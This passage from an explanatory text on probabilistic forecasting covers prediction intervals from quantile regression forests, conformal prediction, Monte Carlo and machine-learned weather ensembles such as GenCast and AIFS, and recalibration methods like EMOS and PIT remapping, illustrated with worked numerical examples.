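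### Why the intervals can be too wide or too narrow

Intervals become too wide when a leaf mixes dissimilar cases. Suppose sales rise with temperature, and a leaf covers a temperature range over which mean sales climb evenly from 450 to 550 bagels. If sales at any given temperature have a standard deviation of 40, the outcomes in the leaf have a standard deviation of about 49. The extra spread comes from the predictable difference between cool and warm days, not from chance.

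Irrelevant predictors make this worse. If only one of 30 predictors matters and the algorithm considers ten at each split, the relevant one is available at only a third of splits. Starting from 1,000 cases, about seven halvings produce leaves of eight cases. Only two or three of those halvings would use the relevant predictor, so a typical leaf would still span between an eighth and a quarter of that predictor's range. The other splits shrink the leaves without making their cases more alike, and the weights move closer to those of climatology.

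Intervals become too narrow when the forest concentrates its weight on too few cases. With ten equally weighted outcomes, the 90% interval runs from the smallest (the 0.05 quantile) to the largest (the 0.95 quantile). As with a ten-member ensemble, this interval contains a new outcome from the same distribution only 82% of the time. Averaging over many trees spreads the weight over more cases, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

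An interval can also have the wrong centre. If sales peak at a certain temperature, past days near that temperature had lower expected sales than a day exactly at it, so a weighted average of those days is too low a forecast for a day at the peak.

### Intervals from out-of-bag errors

Zhang, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Random Forest Prediction Intervals*, propose a simpler way to get intervals from a forest. For each past case, they average the forecasts of the trees that were not trained on it and record the error. For a 90% interval, they find the size that 90% of these errors do not exceed, then add it to and subtract it from the forest's ordinary forecast for the new case. The method needs no extra trees and assumes that errors have the same distribution for every case.

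They compared these out-of-bag intervals with QRF intervals and with split conformal intervals, which come from fitting the forest to half the data and measuring its errors on the other half. The tests used 90 simulated settings and 60 real datasets of 96 to 45,730 cases. Out-of-bag and split conformal intervals had coverage close to the intended 90%, while QRF coverage was well above 90% on some datasets and well below it on others. Out-of-bag intervals were narrower than split conformal intervals on almost all the real datasets, and they were usually no wider than QRF intervals except where QRF coverage was too low.

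The out-of-bag method is more stable because it estimates one error distribution from all the data, whereas a QRF estimates a new distribution for every case from a small neighbourhood. But the out-of-bag method gives every interval the same width. Suppose the baker's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 40 on weekdays and 120 at weekends. An interval of 115 bagels either side of the forecast contains 90% of outcomes overall, but 99.6% on weekdays and only 66% at weekends.

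Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. At a point where the error variance was more than twice the average, the out-of-bag and split conformal intervals had far too little coverage, and QRF intervals did better. But QRF intervals weren't better everywhere the spread varied, because the QRF's estimates are noisier. Zhang and colleagues suggest plotting the out-of-bag errors against the forecasts to check whether the spread is roughly constant. They also tested a point far from nearly all the training data. In some settings, the coverage there was close to zero for the out-of-bag and split conformal intervals and far too low for the QRF. They don't recommend any of the methods at such a point.

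The QRF may have performed poorly partly because Zhang and colleagues chose its leaf size and the number of predictors considered at each split to minimise the squared error of the mean forecast. Berkowitz, Altman and Loughin (2025), in *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals*, simulated 108 scenarios and estimated the 0.1 quantile in each. In the vast majority, the share of outcomes below the estimate differed significantly from 10%, both with default tuning parameters and with parameters tuned for the mean.

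They instead choose the settings that bring the out-of-bag coverage of the required quantile closest to its target. For an interval, they pair every lower quantile with every upper quantile from their candidate forests and keep the narrowest interval that contains at least the intended share of out-of-bag outcomes. The resulting intervals were competitive with those of other forest methods.

Requiring the narrowest pair matters because a forest that ignored the predictors and returned climatology would also have nearly perfect coverage. When different forests estimate the two ends, the quantiles can cross.

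### Splits that look beyond the mean

A QRF keeps whole distributions in its leaves but still chooses its splits by looking at means. The sum of squared distances in the bagel example is lowest when the quantity

(n_L × n_R / n²) × (mean of left group − mean of right group)²

is highest, where n_L and n_R are the sizes of the two groups and n is their total. If a predictor changes the spread of the outcomes but not their mean, the two means are equal apart from chance, and the split looks worthless.

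Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, test Meinshausen's method on 2,000 simulated cases with 40 predictors, of which only one matters. When that predictor is above zero, the standard deviation of the outcome rises from 1 to 2 while the mean stays at 0, so the true 0.9 quantile rises from 1.28 to 2.56. Meinshausen's method did not detect the change at all. A forest that misses it will put the 0.9 quantile at about 1.9 for every case. Overall, 90% of outcomes fall below 1.9, as they should, but the share is 97% where the standard deviation is 1 and 83% where it is 2.

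The generalized random forest chooses splits that separate high outcomes from low ones. To estimate the 0.9 quantile, the algorithm finds the 0.9 quantile of the group it is splitting, labels each case 1 if its outcome is above that value and 0 otherwise, then makes an ordinary split with the labels as the outcome. In the simulation, about 3% of cases on the quiet side have a label of 1, compared with 17% on the volatile side, so the split is easy to find. For several quantiles at once, the labels record which two quantiles each outcome falls between.

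Athey and colleagues also make the trees "honest": each tree uses half its cases to choose the splits and the other half to fill the leaves. An unusual outcome therefore can't both influence a split and determine the forecast in the resulting leaf. In the simulation, honesty made the estimated quantiles vary more smoothly. Together with some further conditions, it also allows a proof that the error of an estimated quantile is approximately normal in large samples, which gives a confidence interval for the quantile itself.

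Ćevid, Michel and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Random Forests*, go further and choose the split that makes the two groups' whole distributions differ most. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar outcomes are within each group with how similar they are across groups:

MMD² = (average similarity within the left group) + (average similarity within the right group) − 2 × (average similarity across groups)

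The similarity of two outcomes u and v is exp(−(u − v)²/2σ²), which is 1 if they are equal and close to 0 if they are far apart. The scale σ is the median distance between pairs of outcomes. For example, a group with outcomes 4 and 6 and a group with outcomes 0 and 10 both have a mean of 5, so an ordinary split criterion, which compares means, does not distinguish them. With σ = 5, the average similarities are 0.96 and 0.57 within the groups and 0.61 across them, so the squared MMD is about 0.32. Comparing every pair would be slow for large groups, so the software uses a fast random approximation.

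The method also works when each case has several outcomes. Ćevid and colleagues use it to estimate the joint distribution of six air pollutants at a place with no monitoring station. In the earlier example of frost at 50 farms, the forest would reweight whole past nights, so its forecast would preserve the tendency of some farms to freeze together, which basic BMA can't do.

For a single outcome, the ordinary splitting rule is still hard to improve on. *Distributional Split Criteria for Random Forests* (Koemen, 2026) compared the rules within the same software, changing nothing else. MMD splits improved the CRPS in simulations where only the spread or shape of the distribution changed, and on Californian house price data. Ordinary splits did better on wine quality data and slightly better on another standard benchmark. Koemen argues that a rule sensitive to every kind of change is noisier,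 and is worth using only if there are changes beyond the mean and enough data to find them.

The evidence for distributional splits was much stronger with several outcomes. When only the correlation between outcomes changed, these splits improved the energy score (a version of the CRPS for several outcomes) in every run. Koemen recommends ordinary splits for a single outcome unless the data clearly show changes in spread or tails. *Extremal Random Forests* (2022) also describes ordinary forest weights as poorly suited when the quantiles change in ways the mean does not reveal.

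### Using the method on time series

A quantile regression forest does not use the order of its cases, so the forecaster has to include past values among the predictors. Suppose the baker wants to forecast sales three days ahead. The row for a past Thursday has that day's sales as its outcome. Its predictors are what the baker knew on Monday, such as recent sales, the day of the week being forecast, and Monday's weather forecast for Thursday. Using Thursday's actual weather would make the forest look more accurate in testing than it would be in use. A forecast four days ahead needs different rows, so forecasters usually fit one forest for each horizon.

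Meinshausen's theorem does not cover such data, because sales on successive days are not independent. Shiraishi, Nakamura and Shibuki (2022), in *Time series quantile regression using random forests*, prove consistency for a version with honest trees and the splitting rule of Athey and colleagues. In their model, each value is a fixed, smooth function of the last few values plus a random shock, and the influence of the distant past fades quickly. The shocks always have the same distribution, so the forecast distribution can shift but its width never changes. Shiraishi and colleagues also apply the method to the Nikkei stock index, where it responded more to changes in volatility than an older method did. Their model does not allow volatility to change, so the theorem doesn't explain that result.

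A forest has to be tested on data from after the period it was fitted to. Random cross-validation would often forecast a Wednesday with a forest fitted to the Tuesday and Thursday around it, which probably had similar weather and the same local events, so the errors would look too small. Out-of-bag errors have the same flaw, so intervals built from them are likely to be too narrow for time series. A sounder test fits the forest on data up to a certain date, forecasts the period that follows, then moves the date forward and repeats. This requires many fits, but *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) notes that the work stays manageable because each fit supplies every quantile.

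Fitting one forest per horizon also leaves out how sales on different days are related. Suppose the forecasts for Saturday and Sunday both have a mean of 500 bagels and a standard deviation of 80, and are roughly normal. If the two days' errors are independent, the 0.95 quantile of total weekend sales is about 1,186. If the errors are always equal, it is about 1,263. The baker can't tell from the two separate forecasts which figure is right, and so can't tell how much flour to order for the weekend.

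A distributional forest can estimate the distribution of the weekend total by treating Saturday and Sunday as two outcomes of one case. Alternatively, one can draw a value for Saturday from the one-day-ahead forecast, add it to the predictors as if it had been observed, and then draw a value for Sunday. Repeating this 1,000 times gives 1,000 possible weekends, each with its own total.

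## How does a simulation ensemble produce a distribution?

The 1,000 possible weekends that the baker drew from a random forest are a small simulation ensemble. The method works with any model that calculates the next state of something from the current one, whether that model is the equations of the atmosphere, a neural network or a line of arithmetic. Statisticians call it the Monte Carlo method, after the casino. It has five steps:

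1. Write a model that calculates each step from the one before.
2. Choose probability distributions for whatever is uncertain, such as the starting state, the parameters and the random shocks.
3. Draw one starting state and one set of parameters, then run the model to the end of the forecast period, drawing new shocks at every step.
4. Repeat with fresh draws, hundreds or thousands of times.
5. Treat the runs as a sample from the predictive distribution. The share of runs in which an event happens is its forecast probability, and sorting the runs gives the quantiles.

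### Fifty years of growth

Suppose a forecaster wants a distribution for the size of an economy up to 50 years from now. Trend growth is uncertain, with a normal distribution that has a mean of 2% a year and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Each year, growth also departs from the trend by a random shock with a standard deviation of 2 points. If we measure growth in logarithms, each simulation run can add up the yearly rates. One run might draw a trend of 2.3% and shocks of −1.1 and +2.4 points in the first two years. Growth in those years would be 1.2% and 4.7%, or 5.9 points in total.

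This model is simple enough to check against an exact formula. The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to 4h after h years. An error in the trend repeats every year, so its effect has a standard deviation of 0.5h and a variance of 0.25h². The standard deviation of cumulative growth is therefore

√(4h + 0.25h²)

| Years ahead | Shocks alone | Trend alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
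| 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 25.0 | 28.7 |

Shocks account for nearly all the uncertainty in a one-year forecast. Shocks and uncertainty about the trend contribute equally at 16 years, and the trend contributes more after that. The 90% interval for the size of the economy in 50 years runs from 1.7 to 4.4 times its present size. A forecaster who simulated only the shocks would get 2.2 to 3.4 times. If the assumptions above are right, that narrower interval would contain the outcome only 58% of the time. At one year, the same omission would lower coverage only from 90% to 89%.

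Each run has to keep the same trend for all 50 years. If the program drew a new trend every year, the errors would mostly cancel out, as the shocks do, and the standard deviation after 50 years would be 14.6 points instead of 28.7. This mistake is hard to notice because each run still looks plausible.

### Questions about whole paths

Every run is a complete path, so a forecaster can use an ensemble to estimate probabilities that involve several dates or places at once. In the growth example, the chance that the economy is smaller than today after ten years is only 0.7%. The chance that it is smaller than today at the end of at least one of those ten years is about one in five, because a bad first or second year can outweigh the little growth built up by then. The forecaster estimates this chance as the share of runs that are below the starting level at the end of at least one year.

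Separate forecasts for each of the ten years could not give that answer. They show a 17% chance of being below the starting level after the first year and smaller chances after that, and all ten chances add up to 43%. The chance of being below the starting level in at least one year is therefore between 17% and 43%, but its exact value depends on how often the same run is below it in more than one year.

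Counting runs also works for events that span several places. A forecaster can add up the rain over a river basin in each run and estimate the chance of exceeding a dam's capacity from the share of runs that do, or count the runs in which 50 farms all freeze on the same night. These estimates depend on the model getting the links between places and dates right, which checking one place at a time does not test.

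### How many runs are enough?

If an event has probability p, the share of M runs in which it happens has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/M)

For the flood that occurred in 30 of 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, so the model's true probability is probably between 2% and 4%. With only 50 runs, the standard error would be 2.4 points, nearly as large as the estimated probability. An event with a 1% chance per run does not occur in about 60% of 50-run ensembles. Estimating that 1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 runs.

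The standard error of a quantile is approximately

√(α(1 − α)/M) / f(q)

where α is the quantile's probability and f(q) is the density of the distribution at the quantile. The density is low in the tails, so the runs there are far apart and the estimate is less precise. For a normal distribution, the formula gives these figures:

| Quantile | Standard error with 50 runs | Runs needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
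|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | about 630 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | about 1,800 |
| 0.99 | 0.53 | about 5,600 |
| 0.999 | – | about 35,000 |

The errors are in units of the distribution's standard deviation. The table has no figure for the 0.999 quantile with 50 runs because that quantile lies above the largest run in 95% of such ensembles. Distributions with heavier tails need more runs to reach the same error, and halving the error always takes four times as many runs.

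These formulas measure how close the ensemble is to the model's distribution, which may differ from the distribution of real outcomes. A million runs of the growth model with a fixed trend would give a standard deviation after 50 years of 14.1 points, accurate to about 0.01, but the 90% intervals would still contain only 58% of outcomes. Extra runs also improve the average score only slightly. A perfect 50-member ensemble has an expected CRPS only 2% worse than that of the full distribution, so a forecaster who already has 50 runs usually gains more from a better model than from more runs, unless the decision depends on the far tail.

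### Ensembles in weather forecasting

In 1969, Edward Epstein set out a general framework for probabilistic weather forecasting. He proposed calculating how the averages and covariances of the atmospheric variables change over time, but the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of variables. A modern global forecast has about 87 million values at each step, and so almost 4 quadrillion pairs of values. Raftery and colleagues credit Cecil Leith with the practical solution, in 1974, of running a model several times from different starting states.

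According to Kocsis and Baran, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction both began running ensembles operationally in 1992. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble now runs four times a day, with 51 members on a grid of about 9 km, and forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

The starting states must be chosen carefully because a random disturbance to the atmosphere often dies out instead of growing into a different forecast. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe two sources of variation that ECMWF combines. One is a set of parallel estimates of the current weather, which differ because the observations and the model are imperfect. The other is a set of disturbances known as singular vectors, calculated to grow as fast as possible over the first days of the forecast. ECMWF also adds random changes to the model's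 equations during each run.

### Why the spread is usually too small

An ensemble reflects only the sources of uncertainty that its designers chose to vary. Raftery and colleagues list several sources in a weather forecast, such as the weather at the edges of a regional model's map, the approximations for processes like cloud formation, and the division of the atmosphere into grid cells. They argue that most ensembles cover only some of these, and probably only in part, so some underdispersion seems inevitable. The range of their own five-member ensemble missed 71% of temperatures, and its members differed only in the source of their starting state.

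Ensemble members run with the same model share its errors. Suppose the members vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and an unknown model error, also with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, shifts them all by the same amount. The ensemble mean then has a typical error of 2.1 °C, and 90% intervals taken from the members contain only about three quarters of outcomes.

Meteorologists check for this with the spread-skill ratio, which is the average spread of the members divided by the typical error of their mean. It is 1 for a calibrated ensemble, below 1 for an underdispersed one and about 0.7 in the example above. ECMWF adds the singular vectors partly to make the ensemble more reliable by increasing its spread, so they can make up for uncertainty that the ensemble leaves out elsewhere.

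How well an ensemble performs also depends on what it is compared with. Modellers often compare forecasts with an analysis, a weather centre's best estimate of the actual weather on a grid, based on observations and a short forecast. A thermometer or wind gauge measures one spot, where the weather can differ a lot from the average over a grid cell. Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's physics-based and machine-learned ensembles with wind measurements at 9,246 stations in late 2025. Both were strongly underdispersed and had a worse CRPS than climatology before statistical correction. The underdispersion lessened at longer range, where the members had spread further apart.

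### Why most early machine-learned forecasts were too smooth

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten physics-based models on many measures of accuracy. Most of the early ones were trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, the mean is a half-strength storm over both, which is not one of the possible outcomes. The weather maps from such a model get blurrier the further ahead it forecasts.

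Blurring is a particular problem for quantities calculated from the forecast, such as wind speed. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the west or from the east, the mean wind is zero, even though a calm day is impossible. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, found a large bias of this kind towards low wind speeds in the GraphCast model.

Running a model like GraphCast from many starting states produces an ensemble whose members are too similar, because the model smooths its forecasts. Price and colleagues built an ensemble from GraphCast in this way and added random disturbances to increase its spread. The ensemble was still consistently overconfident, and it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on only 27% of the measures they compared.

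### GenCast: drawing tomorrow's weather from noise

Google DeepMind's GenCast produces a random draw from the possible weather states instead of their mean. It is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to a real weather state from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. The network learns to recover the original from the noisy version and the two preceding states.

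GenCast makes a forecast by starting from pure noise and refining it repeatedly. At first the noise is compatible with many possible futures, so the network's estimate is close to their blurry average. Each refinement mixes part of that estimate with the remaining noise, which happens to fit some futures better than others. The result gradually settles on one future and becomes a sharp map of the weather 12 hours ahead. GenCast then uses that map as the current weather and repeats the procedure with new noise, taking 30 steps to cover 15 days.

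In probability terms, each step is a draw from the distribution of the next state given the last two, and multiplying these distributions together gives the distribution of the whole path:

p(X₁, …, X₃₀ | X₀, X₋₁) = p(X₁ | X₀, X₋₁) × p(X₂ | X₁, X₀) × … × p(X₃₀ | X₂₉, X₂₈)

X₀ and X₋₁ are the current and previous states of the atmosphere. Repeating the calculation with different noise gives another ensemble member. GenCast also varies the starting states, using disturbances from ERA5's uncertainty estimates.

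Price and colleagues compared 50 members of GenCast with 50 members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 2019 weather. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast range. Its spread-skill ratios were usually close to 1 and its rank histograms tended to be flat. For Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019, the tracks forecast by GenCast's members varied widely a week before landfall and converged as the storm approached.

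They also used the cost-loss rule to estimate what the forecasts would be worth to someone deciding whether to prepare for extreme heat, on a scale where climatology is worth 0 and perfect foresight is worth 1. When preparing cost a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, GenCast's next-day forecasts of a once-in-seven-years temperature were worth 1.9 times as much as those of the physics-based ensemble.

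The comparison was with an older version of ECMWF's ensemble, which moved to a finer grid in 2023. It also scored each system against an analysis, a method that Price and colleagues note favours ensembles that are too narrow at short range. In the extreme case of a forecast for the present moment, an ensemble whose members all equalled the analysis would score best.

Diffusion is slow because the network has to run many times for each forecast step. GenCast takes about eight minutes to produce one 15-day member on a single specialised chip. Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ArchesWeatherGen*, reduce the computation by starting from an ordinary deterministic network's forecast and training a variant of diffusion to turn it into realistic weather states. Their model beats ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on all the headline variables of WeatherBench, a standard test for weather models.

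### Training a network on the CRPS itself

An alternative is to make the score the training target. The network receives random numbers along with the current weather, so that different random numbers give different forecasts. In each round of training, it produces a small ensemble, often only two members, and the program adjusts the network to lower the fair CRPS. For two members x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, this score simplifies to

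½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|)

The score is zero if the outcome lies between the two members. If both miss on the same side, the score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. For an outcome of 20 °C, forecasts of 18 and 23 score 0, while forecasts of 21 and 24 score 1. Very spread-out forecasts score badly on average because the network draws the two members independently, so both often land far from the outcome on the same side. The expected score is lowest when the members are draws from the true distribution.

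The fair CRPS is essential with two members, because the ordinary CRPS then favors ensembles that are too narrow. For normal distributions, the standard deviation that minimizes the expected ordinary CRPS of a two-member ensemble is 62% too small.

Lang and colleagues used this approach at ECMWF to build AIFS-CRPS, the ensemble version of the centre's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). They found that if one of two members exactly equals the outcome, the fair score is zero wherever the other member is, so training no longer constrains that other member. Exact matches are more likely when computers store numbers with few digits to save time. Their "almost fair" CRPS therefore combines 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one. With two members and normal distributions, the standard deviation that gives the best score is only about 5% too small.

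A 15-day forecast consists of 60 six-hour steps, and each step needs only one run of the network. Lang and colleagues trained the network on chains of up to 12 steps, or three days, so that it would learn to handle its own errors. A 15-day member takes about four minutes on one graphics processor, so 10,000 members, more than enough to estimate the 0.99 quantile, would take 200 processors three to four hours.

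In tests on February to September 2024, AIFS-CRPS scored 5% to 20% better than the physics-based ensemble for most variables above the surface. It did worse in the stratosphere, which had little weight in training. Unusually, its spread was too wide for several variables outside the tropics. Lang and colleagues think this is because its starting states come from the physics-based ensemble, whose singular vectors add more spread than a model with smaller errors needs.

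### One set of 32 random numbers for the whole planet

Google DeepMind's functional generative networks (FGN), described in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), also train on the fair CRPS of two members. Each member receives just 32 random numbers at each six-hour step, which change the network's internal settings in the same way everywhere on Earth. In effect, each member runs a slightly different model, much as physics-based ensembles vary the parameters of their equations.

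This design addresses a gap in the training score, which is computed separately for each place. A separate model for each town could achieve a perfect CRPS everywhere and still forecast storms in a random scatter of unconnected towns. In FGN, the 87 million values in a forecast can vary in only 32 ways at each step, so neighbouring places have to vary together. Alet and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a guarantee, that the easiest way for the network to get every place right is to learn how the places are related.

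Tests of the joint forecasts support the idea. On 2023 weather, FGN's CRPS was on average 6.5% better than GenCast's for single places and 8.7% better for averages over regions of different sizes. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead, though part of that gain came from shorter time steps. FGN produces a 15-day ensemble member in under a minute, eight times faster than GenCast.

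Alet and colleagues train four networks and take an equal number of ensemble members from each. They present this as an informal approximation to Bayesian inference, and it amounts to Bayesian model averaging with equal weights. But all four networks have the same design and learned from the same data, so the ensemble's spread doesn't reflect errors they share.

In testing, some maps contained faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal grid, possibly because 32 random numbers constrain the forecast too much. While checking the validation year, the team also noticed that one of the networks produced unstable forecasts, and replaced it with one trained from a different random start.

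### The systems running in late 2026

ECMWF put its machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation in July 2025 alongside its physics-based one. The current version dates from 12 May 2026, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*. Google released WeatherNext 3, its latest model based on FGN, in August 2026.

| System | Source of the spread | Members | Grid near the surface | Runs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
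| ECMWF physics-based ensemble | Varied starting states and random changes to the equations | 51 | about 9 km | 4 |
| AIFS ENS v2 | Varied starting states and learned noise | 51 | about 31 km | 4 |
| WeatherNext 3 | Learned noise | 64 | about 10 km | 24 |

All three forecast up to 15 days ahead, although 20 of WeatherNext 3's 24 daily runs stop at 48 hours.

In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, ECMWF's own evaluation of the first operational version, Lang and Magnusson report improvements of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble for variables above the surface. For wind near the ground, the physics-based ensemble did better when they compared both with station measurements. Kocsis and Baran also found that AIFS ENS did worse for this wind, with a CRPS about 4% worse at every forecast range. After they statistically corrected both ensembles, the difference was significant only up to about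 four days ahead and at the very end of the forecast range.

The better ensemble also varied between individual cases. Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps in April 2025. Both ensembles gave early warning that an extreme event was possible but forecast too little rain. AIFS ENS underestimated the rain more, probably in part because of its coarser grid. During a heatwave in France two weeks later, its temperature forecasts were closer to the observations than those of the physics-based ensemble.

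ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists unphysical patterns over high ground after about day ten, ensembles that are too wide for a range of variables, false traces of rain in deserts, and blocky clouds. Version 2 replaced the almost fair CRPS with a loss that covers several spatial scales. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report that this and other changes reduced the unphysical patterns and the false rain.

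WeatherNext 3 is partly an attempt to close the gap between grid cells and weather stations. It learns from station measurements as well as analyses, and it uses live satellite images, so it can make a new forecast every hour. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports substantially lower temperature errors than competing global models, even at stations left out of training. Google says its rain forecasts have a CRPS up to 50% better than those of physics-based models, measured against satellite estimates of rainfall. Google still calls the system experimental and tells users never to rely on it alone to protect life and property.

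Machine-learned ensembles are also moving to longer ranges. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). In earlier tests by Lang and colleagues, AIFS-CRPS was clearly better than the physics-based ensemble two to three weeks ahead. Beyond three weeks, the two were about equal after correction for each model's average bias.

AIFS ENS and WeatherNext 3 still depend on physics-based forecasting because they start from ECMWF's analysis of the current weather. When ECMWF prepared a major change to that analysis for 2026, Clare and colleagues found that the change increased errors in the first AIFS version's temperature forecasts by up to 20%. ECMWF had to train version 2 further on data from the new analysis before the change took effect, and Arctic temperature forecasts remained slightly less accurate.

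## How can intervals of the wrong width be corrected?

Forecasters can often correct a predictive distribution without changing the model that produced it. They compare past forecasts with the outcomes and adjust new forecasts to correct the usual errors. Meteorologists call this postprocessing. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) does it for weather ensembles. Some other corrections are simpler, and some work on the output of any method.

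### Ensemble model output statistics

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) in 2005. EMOS replaces the ensemble members with one normal distribution:

N(a + b x̄, c + d S²)

Here x̄ is the ensemble mean and S² the ensemble variance. The coefficients a and b correct the bias, c adds uncertainty that the ensemble leaves out, and d sets how much the day's spread affects the width. Neither c nor d can be negative. If the members come from different sources, each member has its own coefficient in place of the single b.

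Suppose a forecaster has fitted a = 1.2, b = 0.95, c = 2 and d = 1.5 to past temperatures in °C. The ensemble mean is the same on two days, but the members' forecasts are much more spread out on one of them.

| | Members disagree | Members nearly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 | 18.8, 18.9, 19, 19.1, 19.2 |
| Ensemble variance | 2 | 0.02 |
| EMOS mean | 19.25 | 19.25 |
| EMOS variance | 5 | 2.03 |
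| 90% interval | 15.6 to 22.9 | 16.9 to 21.6 |

The forecaster chooses the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS on past forecasts. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS has an exact formula:

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ

Φ and φ are the CDF and density of the standard normal distribution. If the temperature on the first day were 22 °C, z would be 1.23 and the score 1.72. A normal curve with the raw ensemble's mean and variance would score 2.22. A computer searches for the coefficients that minimize the average score over all the past cases.

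Gneiting and colleagues also fitted the coefficients by optimizing the log score, but the resulting intervals were too wide. For temperature, intervals meant to contain 66.7% of outcomes contained 72.7%, compared with 68.6% when the coefficients were fitted using the CRPS. This is probably because the log score heavily penalizes outcomes that were given very low probability, so a few days with very large errors can widen every forecast.

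The EMOS test used the same five-member University of Washington ensemble as the original BMA study and covered 39 days in spring 2000. Each forecast used coefficients estimated from the most recent 40 days. The intervals should contain 66.7% of outcomes.

| Forecast | Temperature: coverage | Width | CRPS | Pressure: coverage | Width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.6 K | 2.07 | 53.9% | 3.9 mb | 1.61 |
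| Ensemble with bias removed | 31.1% | 2.4 K | 1.89 | 40.7% | 2.8 mb | 1.66 |
| EMOS | 68.6% | 5.4 K | 1.61 | 65.9% | 4.7 mb | 1.39 |

Removing each member's bias made the pressure forecasts worse, because it pulled the members closer together and the ensemble was already too narrow.

EMOS can also narrow a forecast. For one pressure forecast at Hope Airport in British Columbia, the members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, while the EMOS interval ran only from 1007.3 to 1011.9. Over the previous 40 days, the ensemble's spread had been only weakly related to the size of its errors, so the fitted d was zero and the unusually wide spread did not widen the EMOS interval. EMOS intervals were narrower than the ensemble's range in 28% of the pressure forecasts.

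A normal distribution has only one peak, so in the Packwood example, where two members forecast about 285 K and three about 291 K, EMOS would put the highest probability between the two groups, while BMA keeps both peaks. For rain, the software described in *Package {ensembleMOS}* replaces the normal distribution with ones that give a positive probability to exactly zero rain. ECMWF tested several calibration methods on its own ensemble, and EMOS gave the best results for every weather variable tested.

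### Remapping the probabilities

Recalibration through the probability integral transform (PIT) needs only a record of past forecast CDFs and outcomes, not an ensemble or a normal curve. Suppose the baker's forecasts always have a standard deviation of 80 bagels, but the errors have a standard deviation of 110. Sales were at or below the stated 0.05 quantile on 11.6% of past days and at or below the stated 0.95 quantile on only 88.4%, so the 90% intervals contained only about 77% of outcomes.

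The record also shows which stated quantile did hold on 95% of days, and here it is the 0.988 quantile. The baker uses it as the new 0.95 quantile, and the stated 0.012 quantile as the new 0.05 quantile. For a forecast centred on 500, the 90% interval widens from 368–632 to 319–681. The same remapping at every level gives a whole new distribution:

G(y) = R(F(y))

F is the original CDF, and R(p) is the share of past PIT values at or below p. In the example, R(0.95) is 0.884 and R(0.988) is 0.95. Gneiting and Ranjan's correction for an overdispersed pool has the same form but uses a smooth curve for R.

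With 200 past forecasts, the standard error of R(0.95) in the example is about 2 percentage points, and the record provides almost no information about the 0.999 quantile. Remapping cannot assign probability to outcomes that the original forecast ruled out. If the training data for a quantile regression forest (QRF) contain no value above 40, its remapped forecast will not go above 40 either.

The correction also averages over all past forecasts. In the earlier example with wild and quiet days, the forecasts had the wrong width every day but a flat PIT histogram, so R(p) would equal p and remapping would change nothing.

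### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the estimated curve R with a counting argument that holds for a record of any size. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a 90% interval, it has five steps:

1. Divide the past cases at random into a training set and a calibration set.
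2. Fit the forecasting model to the training set only.
3. Forecast every case in the calibration set and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
4. Sort the n errors and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 errors, this is the 90th smallest.
5. Add that error to the forecast for the new case, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 calibration cases, every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the outcome falls inside the interval. This holds for any model and any shape of error distribution. A bad model makes the intervals wide, but they still have 90% coverage.

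The rule needs at least nine errors for a 90% interval. With only two, a new error is smaller than the larger of the two just two-thirds of the time. *pyconformal* (2026), which describes a conformal prediction package, reports 63.4% coverage on a river series with a default setting that used two calibration errors. Coverage rose to 79.5% with ten calibration windows and to 90.0% with all the errors known at the time of each forecast.

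### What the guarantee says

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the interval C satisfies

1 − α ≤ P(outcome in C) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

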